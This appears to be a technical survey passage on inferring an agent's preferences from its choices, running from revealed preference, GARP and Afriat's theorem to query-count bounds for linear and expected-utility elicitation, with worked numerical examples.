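# Inferring an agent's hidden preferences from its choices, and how many choices it takes

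## What is recovered, from which choices, and how questions are counted

Preference inference is the problem of using an agent's choices to work out what it wants. The agent may be a shopper, a patient, a firm or a computer program. An observer sees which options the agent had and which one it took, and looks for a rule that explains the choice and predicts later ones. Economists have studied this problem as "revealed preference" since Paul Samuelson's work on consumers in 1938. Computer scientists, who came to it later, call it "preference elicitation" when the observer asks the questions and "inverse reinforcement learning" when the observer watches behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

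In all of these fields the number of choices matters, because each one takes somebody's time. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to compare pairs of outcomes that the US system for allocating donor hearts might produce. Twenty-six people finished the questionnaire, and another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions.

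### Utilities, menus and weights

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. A menu is the set of options the agent chooses from in one round. A query is a menu that the observer picks, usually a pair. We assume for now that the agent chooses exactly, meaning it always takes the option with the highest utility.

An observer who assumes nothing about the form of the function can learn only the order of the agent's preferences from its choices. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same behaviour as utilities of 100, 2 and 1. Finding even the order can take an impractical number of questions. For example, the observer may know only that the agent never prefers less of an attribute to more. Among the options that score equally well on exactly half of the d attributes and zero on the rest, none scores at least as high as another on every attribute.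 The agent may therefore like or dislike each one independently, and the observer can't use an answer about one to predict the next. With 20 attributes there are 184,756 such options. Zilberstein and colleagues build on this construction to prove that finding the best option for just two such agents taken together requires, in the worst case, a number of comparisons exponential in d.

Most of the theory therefore assumes a linear utility, which is a weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d of an option's d measurable attributes, with the weights unknown. The heart study used six attributes (d = 6), including the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the miles a heart travels, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The participants' average weight was 0.37 on life-years and 0.04 on distance.

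Choices can reveal a linear utility only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. An agent with weights w prefers x to y exactly when w·(x − y) is positive. A constant added to every option's utility cancels in that difference, which is why *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats a query as the single vector x − y. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of w·(x − y), so it doesn't change any choice. An observer who can set any menu can distinguish any two weight vectors w and v that point in different directions. Let z = w/|w| − v/|v|. Then w·z is positive and v·z is negative, so the two weight vectors give opposite preferences between options that differ by a small multiple of z.

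The same limits appear in other settings. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) notes that rescaling a buyer's utility never changes what the buyer purchases. For behaviour over many steps, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that two reward functions (utilities attached to the states of a small world) lead to the same best behaviour in every task exactly when they differ by a constant. Here the observer can also recover the scale, because each task adds a reward of known size to the unknown one, and the observer can measure the unknown reward against it.

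By the usual convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which leaves d − 1 free numbers. Comparisons of this kind cannot show that one person cares twice as much about everything as another, so when Zilberstein and colleagues average their participants' weights, the choice of normalisation determines how much each person counts in the average.

The knowledge set contains all the weight vectors consistent with the choices the observer has seen so far. With three attributes, it starts as a triangle. Each comparison between two options x and y divides the triangle along the line w·(x − y) = 0, and the agent's choice rules out the weight vectors on one side.

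### Ten questions for one weight

With two attributes, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the weights are (w, 1 − w) with w between 0 and 1. Suppose the observer offers a choice between A = (1 − m, 0) and B = (0, m). The utility of A is w(1 − m) = w − wm, and that of B is (1 − w)m = m − wm. Both utilities contain the term −wm, so the agent picks A exactly when w exceeds m. Thus m serves as a guess at w, and the agent's choice shows whether the guess was too low.

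Suppose that w is 0.3 and that the observer always sets m at the middle of the remaining interval.

| m | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice | w lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.350 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.175 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.263 | B | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.206 | 0.219 | B | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers confine w to an interval 1/1024 wide, and twenty confine it to about a millionth. This is binary search, and it relies heavily on the assumption of exact choice. If the agent had mistakenly picked A in the first row, the search would have moved to the upper half and never returned to the lower one, so agents who err at random need other methods.

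### Three things to want from the answers

An observer may want to recover the weights themselves or just predict further choices. Or it may have to choose on the agent's behalf and want to avoid serious mistakes.

The example shows how the three relate. Suppose the observer estimates w as v. On a menu with threshold m, this estimate gives a wrong prediction only if m falls between v and w. If the observer acts on that prediction, the agent loses |w − m| in utility, which is at most |w − v|. So when the estimate is accurate, wrong predictions occur only on menus where the two options are nearly tied, and the agent loses little from them. But correct predictions and zero loss do not imply an accurate estimate. If w is below 0.9 and every menu the agent ever meets has m = 0.9, then any estimate below 0.9 predicts every choice correctly and causes no loss, yet the observer cannot tell whether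 w is 0.1 or 0.8.

Zilberstein and colleagues aim to estimate the weights because a guarantee of small losses on one set of options does not generally carry over to another, and the feasible policies for allocating hearts change with donor supply and clinical practice. An estimate within ε of the true weight direction gives every option of unit length a utility within ε of the true one, so an observer who chooses by that estimate loses at most 2ε on any menu of such options.

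Prediction accuracy also counts every error equally, even when the two options are so close that choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. After the main questionnaire, each participant in the heart study answered ten more comparisons, drawn at random. The learned weights matched 75.8% of the answers. Counting misses as correct when those weights put the two options within 0.1 of each other raised the figure to 91.2%, so nearly two thirds of the misses were fairly close calls. The rest could come from careless answers or nonlinear preferences, and ten questions per person are too few to tell which.

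Theorists who study the harm from wrong guesses usually measure regret, the total utility lost over all rounds by acting on the observer's guess instead of the agent's best option.

### Who sets the menus

So far the observer has picked every menu. Often it cannot, and the menus come from a random process or from a source the observer assumes nothing about. Theorists model the second kind of source as an adversary, because a guarantee that holds for the worst possible sequence of menus holds for any sequence.

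If menus are random, with m drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the interval around w is about 2/T wide after T menus. Narrowing it to 1/1024 takes about 2,000 random menus but only ten well-chosen ones, because most random thresholds land outside the interval, where the observer already knows the answer. The sample complexity is the number of observed choices needed when menus are random, and the query complexity is the number needed in the worst case when the observer picks the menus. For a buyer with linear utility over d goods, Balcan and colleagues show that predicting all but a fraction ε of purchases at random prices takes on the order of d/ε observations, up to logarithmic factors. If the observer sets the prices, on the order of nd purchases reveal the weights exactly, where n is the number of binary digits in each weight. An extra digit of precision doubles 1/ε but adds only about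 d purchases when the observer sets the prices.

Random menus can also be useless for recovering weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives the example of pairs in which one option is better on every attribute. Every possible weight vector then produces the same answer, so prediction is trivial but no number of answers narrows the knowledge set. The paper also proves that prediction from random pairs is always feasible when the agent chooses without error, with a sample size that grows in proportion to d/ε, so the difficulty is in recovering the weights.

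An adversary can do the same on purpose by offering m = 0.5 forever. Amin and colleagues point out that this does little harm to an observer who only has to act well, because after one demonstration it can copy the agent's choice. Against an adversary, the sensible target is therefore few mistakes or small losses, and in the two-attribute example the total loss stays small whatever the menus are. Suppose the observer recommends whichever option is best at the midpoint of its current interval, then sees the agent's choice. It errs only when m lies between the midpoint and w. The loss is then less than half the interval's length, and the correction leaves less than half the interval. The losses therefore sum to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, however many rounds follow. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) studies this arrangement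 for d attributes. How the total loss grows with d remained an open question until September 2026.

### The counting floor

Counting the possible answers shows that no scheme can find w to within 1/1024 in fewer than ten yes-or-no questions. There are at most 2^T possible sequences of T answers, and the observer's conclusion depends only on the answers, so the observer can reach at most 2^T different conclusions. There are 1,024 intervals of width 1/1024 to tell apart, and 2^T is less than 1,024 when T is less than 10.

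With d attributes there are d − 1 free numbers, each with about 1/ε distinguishable values, and so about (1/ε)^(d−1) cases. Setting 2^T at least equal to that gives

T ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε),

or, roughly, d log(1/ε) answers. Zilberstein and colleagues give the argument in full. They choose a set of weight vectors such that any two of them disagree by more than 2ε about the utility of some option, and show that such a set can have at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) members, for some constant c. If two members led to the same sequence of answers, the observer would return the same estimate for both, and that estimate would be off by more than ε for at least one of them. Their participants could also answer "too close to call", so T answers distinguish 3^T cases and the logarithm has base 3. The bound covers randomised methods as well, provided they never fail.

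For the heart study, with six attributes and an accuracy of 0.05, the formula gives about 22 yes-or-no answers or 14 three-way ones. Both figures omit the constant c, so they indicate scale rather than strict minimums. In practice, the participants who finished needed an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), roughly three times the three-way figure.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on how many answers an observer needs, but not which questions to ask. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) show in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* that cutting the knowledge set into equal halves each time can leave one direction almost unknown. For example, cutting a long thin rectangle lengthwise halves its area but leaves its length unchanged, so the observer learns almost nothing. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by running a binary search along one axis of the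 weight space at a time, which takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions, close to the lower bound.

Lobel and colleagues also derive a similar lower bound on mistakes. In their problem, an adversary names a direction, and the observer guesses the hidden vector's value along it and learns only whether the guess was too high. The adversary can name the d coordinate axes in rotation. Information about one coordinate doesn't help with another, so the observer faces d separate binary searches and makes on the order of d log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes, even if it knows the whole sequence of directions in advance.

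The minimum number of choices falls when each choice carries more than one bit. A menu of k options allows k different answers, so T choices can distinguish up to k^T cases, and the minimum shrinks by a factor of log₂ k. With 32 options per menu, the 22 answers in the heart example become 5, if the observer can find menus that split the knowledge set evenly. A continuous menu can remove this bound. If the agent can pick any point on the unit sphere, the best point is the direction of w, so a single choice reveals it. But few people could find that point, and part of the appeal of pairwise comparisons is that they are easier to answer.

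Purchases lie in between. A buyer who wants goods in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes, buys them in those proportions, so Balcan and colleagues need only a constant number of purchases to learn the proportions. A buyer with linear utility spends the budget on goods in order of weight per unit of price, so the basket shows which goods ranked high enough to be bought, but not their exact weights.

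Amin and colleagues get many bits from one demonstration. Their observer designs a task in which the agent, in every state, can either stay and keep collecting that state's reward or leave for a reference state worth zero. The observer also adds a known bonus or penalty to each state. Each demonstration then gives a yes-or-no answer for every state, so the observer can run a binary search for each state's reward in parallel. On the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations suffice, however many states there are. The total number of bits is the same as before, but the agent must now act optimally in every state of the task, not just pick the better of two options.

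## Testing whether purchases fit a utility function, from 1938

The binary search in the first section works because the agent has a linear utility. Economists began with the more basic question of whether a record of purchases fits any utility function. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to answer it from prices and quantities alone. If an agent buys basket x when it could have afforded basket y, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. The agent could have afforded y if p·y ≤ p·x, where p lists the prices at the time of purchase and p·x is the amount the agent spent. The inference assumes that the agent always buys the best basket it can afford and that its tastes don't change between purchases.

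Suppose an agent buys apples and bread twice. Call one apple and two loaves the bread basket, and two apples and one loaf the apple basket.

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Agent buys | It costs | The other basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | bread basket | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | apple basket | 5 | 4 |

Each time, the agent buys more of the more expensive good. When bread was more expensive, it could have bought the apple basket for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on more food. If more is better, it must strictly prefer the bread basket. By the same reasoning, its purchase when apples were more expensive implies that it strictly prefers the apple basket, so no utility function in which more is better fits both purchases. Without the assumption that more is better, any set of purchases would pass the test, because an agent that is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

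Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out exactly this kind of contradiction between two purchases.

### Longer cycles

According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), Samuelson thought the weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function. Rose proved in 1958 that the axiom also rules out longer contradictions when there are only two goods. With three goods, longer contradictions can still occur. In the next example, the agent spends its whole budget of 2 on one unit of one good each time.

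| Price of apples | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | bread |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | cheese |

The agent picks apples over cheaper bread, bread over cheaper cheese, and cheese over cheaper apples. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because the agent couldn't afford apples when it bought bread, bread when it bought cheese, or cheese when it bought apples. But no utility function fits all three, because it would have to rank apples above bread, bread above cheese, and cheese above apples.

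Jean Ville in 1946 and Hendrik Houthakker in 1950 extended the condition to chains of any length. Peters and Wakker (1996) credit both with showing that this extended condition, the strong axiom, is necessary and sufficient for a preference relation to explain a demand function, which specifies what the agent would buy at every price and income.

An observer never has a full demand function, only a list of purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition that suits such a list. Take any purchases 1, 2, …, m such that the agent could have afforded basket 2 when it bought basket 1, basket 3 when it bought basket 2, and so on, and finally basket 1 when it bought basket m. GARP requires that at every step the forgone basket cost exactly as much as the basket bought. If any forgone basket was cheaper, the record contains a contradiction. Unlike Houthakker's axiom,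 GARP allows exact ties, so the agent can be indifferent between several baskets on the same budget.

### Afriat's theorem

A record of purchases must satisfy GARP to fit a utility function. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is also sufficient for any finite record, and his proof shows how to construct the function.

Number the purchases 1 to n, with prices p_i and baskets x_i, and let c_ij = p_i·(x_j − x_i). This is how much more basket j would have cost than basket i on the day the agent bought basket i, and it is negative if j was cheaper. By Afriat's theorem, the record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers φ_i and positive numbers λ_i such that, for every pair i and j,

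φ_j ≤ φ_i + λ_i c_ij.

Here φ_i serves as the utility of basket i and λ_i as the utility of one more unit of money at purchase i. The inequality requires the utility of basket j to be at most the utility of basket i plus the utility of the extra money that j would have cost at purchase i.

Given such numbers, the observer can write down a utility for every basket x, bought or not:

u(x) = the smallest of φ_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i) over all purchases i.

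Each purchase j defines a plane that has height φ_j at basket x_j and slopes according to that day's prices, and u is the height of the lowest plane at each point. The inequalities keep every other plane at or above φ_j at x_j, so u(x_j) = φ_j. At any other basket the agent could have afforded at purchase j, plane j is no higher than φ_j, so u is no higher either. Each chosen basket therefore has the highest utility the agent could afford, which means u fits the record.

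In the apple-and-bread record c₁₂ and c₂₁ are both −1. The inequalities then require φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − λ₂, and adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which positive numbers cannot satisfy. Now swap the purchases, so that the agent buys the apple basket when bread is dear and the bread basket when apples are dear. Each costs 4, and the other basket would have cost 5. Both c's are now +1, and φ₁ = φ₂ = 4 with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 will do. For a apples and b loaves, the formula gives

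u(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b.

The existence proof is easiest when there are no exact ties. If every purchase had passed up some cheaper basket from the record, then moving from each purchase to a cheaper basket it passed up would eventually lead back to an earlier purchase, and GARP would fail. So if GARP holds, at least one purchase passed up nothing cheaper. We can set that purchase aside and find numbers for the rest. We then give it a φ low enough to stay under the ceilings set by the other purchases, and a λ large enough that the ceilings it sets are above their utilities. Fostel and colleagues point out that Afriat's original induction is correct only when there are no ties. Erwin Diewert and Hal Varian later gave complicated proofs that cover ties, and Fostel and colleagues found a simpler one that still adds one purchase at a time.

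Because u is the minimum of several planes, it is continuous and concave, which roughly means that extra goods bring diminishing returns. Any record that fits some more-is-better utility therefore also fits a concave one, which means that finitely many purchases from ordinary budgets can never refute diminishing returns.

### Checking a list of purchases

The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of purchases, but Varian found that the test doesn't require listing them. Each purchase becomes a node in a graph.

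1. Draw an arrow from i to j if the agent could have afforded basket j when it bought basket i.
2. Whenever a chain of arrows leads from i to j, add a direct arrow from i to j. A standard graph algorithm does this in about n³ steps.
3. For every arrow from i to j, check whether basket i was strictly cheaper than basket j on the day the agent bought basket j. If it was for any pair, the record violates GARP. Otherwise it satisfies GARP.

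For a thousand purchases this takes about a billion elementary steps, a small job for a computer. The method of Fostel and colleagues finds the φ's and λ's in a similar number of steps.

The test is fast because it checks only whether some utility function fits the purchases. Narrower hypotheses can be much harder to test. For example, economists often assume that an agent's ranking of foods does not depend on how much clothing it has, a property called weak separability. Testing a list of purchases for this property is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024) gives a test that runs in polynomial time but may reject a separable agent with a small probability that the observer sets.

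A pass means little if the agent had few chances to fail. If its income grows while prices stay fixed, each smaller budget lies inside the larger ones, and an agent that spends its whole budget cannot violate GARP. Even in the apple-and-bread example, where the budget lines cross, only a third of each line lies inside the other budget. An agent that spent 5 each time by picking a random point on the budget line would violate GARP only when both points fell in those thirds, or one time in nine.

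### How far from consistent

A record either satisfies GARP or fails it, and few real agents would pass over a long enough record. Afriat proposed ignoring small savings. For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most e times as much as x. The efficiency index is the largest e at which the record satisfies GARP under this stricter rule. The observer can find it by binary search, running the graph check at each value of e.

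In the apple-and-bread record, the agent spent 5 each time and the basket it passed up cost 4. The revealed preferences hold only if 4 ≤ 5e, so there are none when e is below 0.8. At exactly 0.8 they are ties, which GARP permits, and above 0.8 they contradict each other, so the index is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of wasted money, and the example supports this interpretation. If the agent likes the apple basket at least as much as the bread basket, then when it paid 5 for the bread basket, it could have done as well for 4 by buying the apple basket. If it likes the bread basket at least as much, it wasted the same amount on the apple basket. So under any utility function it wasted at least a fifth of its money in one of the two rounds. Under the function u that fitted the swapped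 purchases, it never wasted more than a fifth, because both baskets have a utility of 4 and no basket that good costs less than 4 at either set of prices.

This reading also suits records that cover only part of what an agent buys. A grocer doesn't know a customer's total budget, but can still ask whether the customer overpaid for what they bought at the shop. The index does not catch every kind of waste. Polisson and Quah give the example of an agent that buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, then two units of each when both cost 2. It spends 10 in total, but would have spent 8 if it had bought the larger basket when prices were low and the smaller one when they were high. The index is still 1, because the agent may have had reasons to want more on the day prices were higher, such as a feast.

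The index also measures the size of errors, not their frequency, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the agent chooses correctly 80% of the time. In a cycle of two purchases, the smaller of the two forgone savings determines the index. An agent that passed up a saving of 40% in one round and 2% in the other scores 0.98, since a small error in the second round could explain the contradiction. An observer can make any record pass by lowering e far enough, so the verdict depends on how much waste the observer is willing to count as error. Work since 2018 on agents whose rationality is unknown has studied a sharper version of this problem.

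A single efficiency number for a whole record cannot show which purchases caused the inconsistencies. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, computed a separate efficiency for each purchase, relaxing only as many budgets as needed to break every cycle. He applied the method to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who earned tokens by working and spent them on items such as cigarettes, milk and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled prices, so some varied by a factor of four.

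Nine of the 38 patients violated GARP at least once, mostly by small amounts. Of the 266 weekly baskets, 14 fell short of full efficiency and only five fell below 95%. The lowest Afriat index for any patient was 0.81, about the same as that of the agent in the example. Some of the violations may not be errors of choice, since the original experimenters noted that a miscount of a single token could account for the violation in at least five patients.

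### What a consistent record leaves open

When a record passes the test, the observer has a utility function that fits it, but usually not the agent's own. In the swapped example, the two baskets can have utilities of 4 and 4, 5 and 4, or 4 and 5, all with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The agent could never afford one basket when it bought the other, so the record does not show which it prefers. Fostel and colleagues prove that, for any number of purchases, if the agent could not afford any of the other baskets each time it bought one, the observer can find Afriat numbers that rank the baskets in any order.

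A record of purchases sets limits on every utility function that fits it. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover these limits without assuming any formula for the utility. They bound an indifference curve, which is the set of all baskets the agent likes exactly as much as a given one.

The indifference curve through the apple basket (two apples and one loaf) shows how many loaves the agent would need to be equally well off with only one apple. If the agent bought the apple basket for 4 when apples cost 1 and loaves 2, it could have had one apple and 1.5 loaves for the same money, so one apple and 1.5 loaves is no better than the apple basket. If it also bought one apple and three loaves for 5 when apples cost 2 and loaves 1, it could have had the apple basket for the same money, so one apple and three loaves is at least as good. At one apple,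 the curve therefore passes between 1.5 and 3 loaves.

An observer who can set prices can narrow the range. If each good costs 1 and the budget is 3, the agent can afford either the apple basket or the bread basket. If it buys the bread basket, two loaves are enough compensation, so the range becomes 1.5 to 2. If it buys the apple basket, it needs at least two loaves as compensation, so the range becomes 2 to 3.

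Many such limits come from chains of purchases, so they require the agent to be consistent over chains, not just pairs. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, warn that Varian's bounds may be uninformative about agents who satisfy only the weak axiom, and derive other bounds for them. The agent whose choices cycled through apples, bread and cheese is one example. Varian used the same methods to forecast purchases at new prices, and learning theorists have studied since 2006 how many purchases a reliable forecast needs.

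### Whether more choices settle it

For purchases from budgets, Andreu Mas-Colell proved in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, the remaining ambiguity disappears as the record grows. The main condition is a limit on how sharply purchases can change with income. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) proves a similar result for choices between pairs of options of almost any kind. The agent chooses without error, and the observer may pick any preferences that fit the choices so far. As choices accumulate, all such picks converge to the agent's true preferences if two conditions hold.

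One condition is that the observer must eventually use options arbitrarily close to every possible option and ask about every pair of the options it uses.

The other condition concerns the family of preferences the observer considers. Every member must be locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as one likes to x and y, with x′ strictly preferred to y′. This rules out whole regions of indifference. The family must also be closed, so that a sequence of its members cannot converge to something outside it.

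Recovery can fail without the closure requirement. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the agent prefers larger numbers, and the observer never asks about 0 itself. The observer might guess that 0 is as good as 1, that utility falls sharply between 0 and 1/k, and that it rises steadily from there. If k is large enough, every number asked about so far lies on the rising part, so the guess fits every answer. As the number of questions grows, the observer can keep raising k, and its guesses converge to the false belief that 0 is at least as good as everything else. Chambers and colleagues show that with no restriction beyond local strictness, the observer can always find guesses that fit every answer but converge to indifference among all options.

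For baskets of goods, the assumption that more of every good is better, together with a weak form of transitivity, gives a closed family of locally strict preferences. So the assumption that more is better, which makes Samuelson's test possible, also lets the observer learn the agent's preferences in the limit.

The estimated preferences also converge when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the pairs are random and the agent picks the option it prefers with a probability above one half, which may vary from pair to pair in ways the observer doesn't know. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the observer chooses the preferences that contradict the fewest answers, this estimate converges in probability to the agent's true preferences.

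Recovering the utility function also requires fixing its scale. *Recovering utility* (2023), by the same three economists, shows that correct preferences do not guarantee a correct utility. Its example rescales a utility v to v/k plus a constant. This leaves the preferences unchanged, but as k grows the function flattens out, and its limit describes an agent who is indifferent between all baskets. To fix the scale, let u(x) be the number such that the agent is indifferent between a basket x and a basket with u(x) units of every good. On this scale, an estimate cannot flatten out while the preferences stay correct.

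None of these limits gives the number of choices needed. To calculate it, Chambers and colleagues need a family of preferences with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of basket pairs for which every possible combination of choices fits some preference in the family. The family of all more-is-better preferences has an infinite VC dimension, because the agent may rank baskets in any order when none contains more of every good than another.

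The guaranteed upper bound on the error after n random pairs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)) for d goods, provided that the VC dimension is finite, the agent's error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, and the utilities share a limit on how steep they can be. Halving the bound takes 4^d times as many choices, which is 16 times as many with two goods and 4,096 times as many with six. The bound may be loose for particular families of utilities. If the utility is linear, the agent answers without error, and the observer can pick the queries, halving the error takes only about d more questions.

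## Questions about gambles, from 1944

Choices among guaranteed outcomes reveal only how the agent ranks them, unless the observer assumes a form for the utility function. Choices among gambles can also show how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Suppose one agent likes $50 almost as much as $100, and another likes it hardly more than getting nothing. Both rank the amounts the same way, but if the observer offers a 60% chance of $100 in place of a guaranteed $50, the first agent refuses and the second accepts.

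In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which such choices measure utility. Their agent chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a known probability. The theorem has four axioms:

- Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent (completeness).
- If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N (transitivity).
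- If it prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M (continuity).
- If it prefers L to M, it also prefers a p chance of L to a p chance of M when both give the same lottery N otherwise, for any p above zero (independence).

An agent satisfies all four exactly when each outcome j has a utility u_j such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, x₁u₁ + … + x_m u_m, where x_j is the probability of outcome j. The utilities are unique up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

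Independence is the most demanding of the four. An agent that prefers a certain $50 to a 60% chance of $100 must also prefer a 10% chance of $50 to a 6% chance of $100, because the second pair is the first with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into each option.

The proof also shows how to measure the utilities. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome j is exactly as good as some gamble with a p_j chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. If the lottery gives outcome j with probability x_j, this turns it into a single gamble with an x₁p₁ + … + x_m p_m chance of the best outcome. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance, so p_j serves as the utility of j.

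Expected utility is therefore a linear utility in which the attributes are probabilities and the weights are the utilities of the outcomes. If $50 has a utility of 0.65, going from nothing to $50 adds 65% as much utility as going from nothing to $100. That figure combines the agent's desire for money with its attitude to risk, which the theorem doesn't separate.

### The standard gamble

The proof turns into a procedure for m outcomes.

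1. Ask the agent to compare outcomes until the best and the worst are clear, and set their utilities to 1 and 0.
2. For each other outcome j, start with the interval from 0 to 1 and let p be its midpoint.
3. Offer j for certain against a p chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. If the agent takes the gamble, u_j is below p. If it takes j, u_j is above p.
4. Keep the half that contains u_j, and repeat until the interval is no wider than ε.

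This is the binary search from the first section, with a probability as the threshold. Measuring each of the m − 2 middle outcomes to within ε takes log₂(1/ε) answers, or (m − 2) log₂(1/ε) in all. Finding the best and worst outcomes takes about 3m/2 more comparisons. For ten outcomes and a precision of 1/1024, that is 13 comparisons to find the best and worst, then 80 answers to measure the rest. The observer doesn't need to rank the middle outcomes separately, because the ranking follows from their utilities.

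No method based on yes-or-no questions can do much better. Teh and Goldberg proved the matching lower bound in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (November 2026) for a slightly different question, in which the agent accepts or rejects a single lottery by comparing it with a private threshold. In their example, a developer sends some conversations to a cautious version of a chatbot and the rest to a permissive one. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and the permissive one to 0.9%, so sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version gives an overall rate of 0.46%. A safety team that only checks this overall rate against a limit has a linear utility, whatever its attitude to risk, because the rate is a weighted average of the two versions' rates.

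The proof of the bound fixes one outcome's utility at 0 and another's at 1, and lets each of the other m − 2 be any multiple of ε from 0 to 1. This gives more than (1/ε)^(m−2) different agents, and telling them apart takes at least (m − 2) log₂(1/ε) answers, by the counting argument from the first section. The same bound applies to the standard gamble, which exceeds it only by the number of opening comparisons.

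Accept-or-reject questions take more answers in practice. The observer offers gambles between a rejected outcome and an accepted one, and searches for the probability at which the agent's answer changes. Two such probabilities can differ by as little as ε², so each search takes about twice as many answers as a search to within ε. With ten outcomes and utilities in steps of 1/32, the procedure takes up to 109 answers, while the formula for the lower bound gives 40.

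An observer who needs only one acceptable lottery can stop much sooner. A linear utility reaches its maximum at a lottery that gives one outcome for certain. So if the agent accepts any lottery at all, it accepts one of these, and m questions, one per outcome, are enough to find it. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), which introduced the search procedure, proves that this task also requires on the order of m questions.

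Accept-or-reject answers may not determine an agent's utilities, however many the observer collects. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent's threshold equals the utility of its favourite. It accepts the favourite and rejects every mixture that includes another outcome, so its answers never show how much worse the other two are. The standard gamble avoids this by using each middle outcome in turn as the threshold.

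### Utility for money

Money can take any value in a range, so the observer can't run a separate search for every amount. It has to choose which amounts to ask about and infer the utilities of the amounts in between.

Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, choose each amount where the most uncertainty remains. They rescale money and utility to run from 0 to 1 and assume that utility rises with money, with diminishing returns. They also assume a Lipschitz condition, under which an extra amount h adds at most L·h to utility, for a known number L. They assume the agent obeys the four axioms and answers without error.

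At every amount y, the utilities in the knowledge set range from a lowest to a highest value. The observer picks the y where this range is widest and sets p to its midpoint. The agent then chooses between y for certain and a probability p of getting the maximum amount. Either choice halves the range at y.

If L = 10, then before any questions the utility of y is at least y, because of diminishing returns, and at most 10y or 1, whichever is smaller, because of the slope limit. The range is widest at y = 0.1, where the utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the first question sets p at 0.55. If the agent takes the certain amount, the lower limit rises at 0.1 and, because of diminishing returns, at every other amount between 0 and 1. That removes half of the area between the two limits. An older method picks y at random. If it picked 0.7, it would set p at 0.85, and the same answer would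 remove only a sixth of the area.

Because of the slope limit, an answer about one amount also gives information about nearby amounts. Among any L/δ + 1 questions (rounding L/δ up), two must concern amounts within δ/L of each other, since all the amounts lie between 0 and 1. The earlier of these two questions halved the range at its amount, and the range at the later amount can be at most δ wider than that halved range. The observer chose the later amount because its range was the widest, so by then every range was at most δ plus half the earlier maximum. Repeating this argument shows that on the order of (L/ε) log(1/ε) questions bring the error below ε.

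In explicit form, after m − 1 answers every utility left in the knowledge set is within

40 L log₂(m)/m

of the true one at every amount. Halving this bound takes slightly more than twice as many questions, whereas with a fixed list of outcomes, halving the error takes one more question per middle outcome. The constant is also large. With L = 10 the bound stays above 1 until about 4,900 questions, and no two of these utilities can differ by more than 1 anyway. In numerical tests, Chen and colleagues found that their method narrowed the knowledge set much faster than random questions did. Their proof of the rate makes no use of diminishing returns, so a tighter bound may be possible.

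As with any binary search, one wrong answer can exclude the true utility for good. Statistical models of choice allow for such errors.

### Agents who distort probabilities

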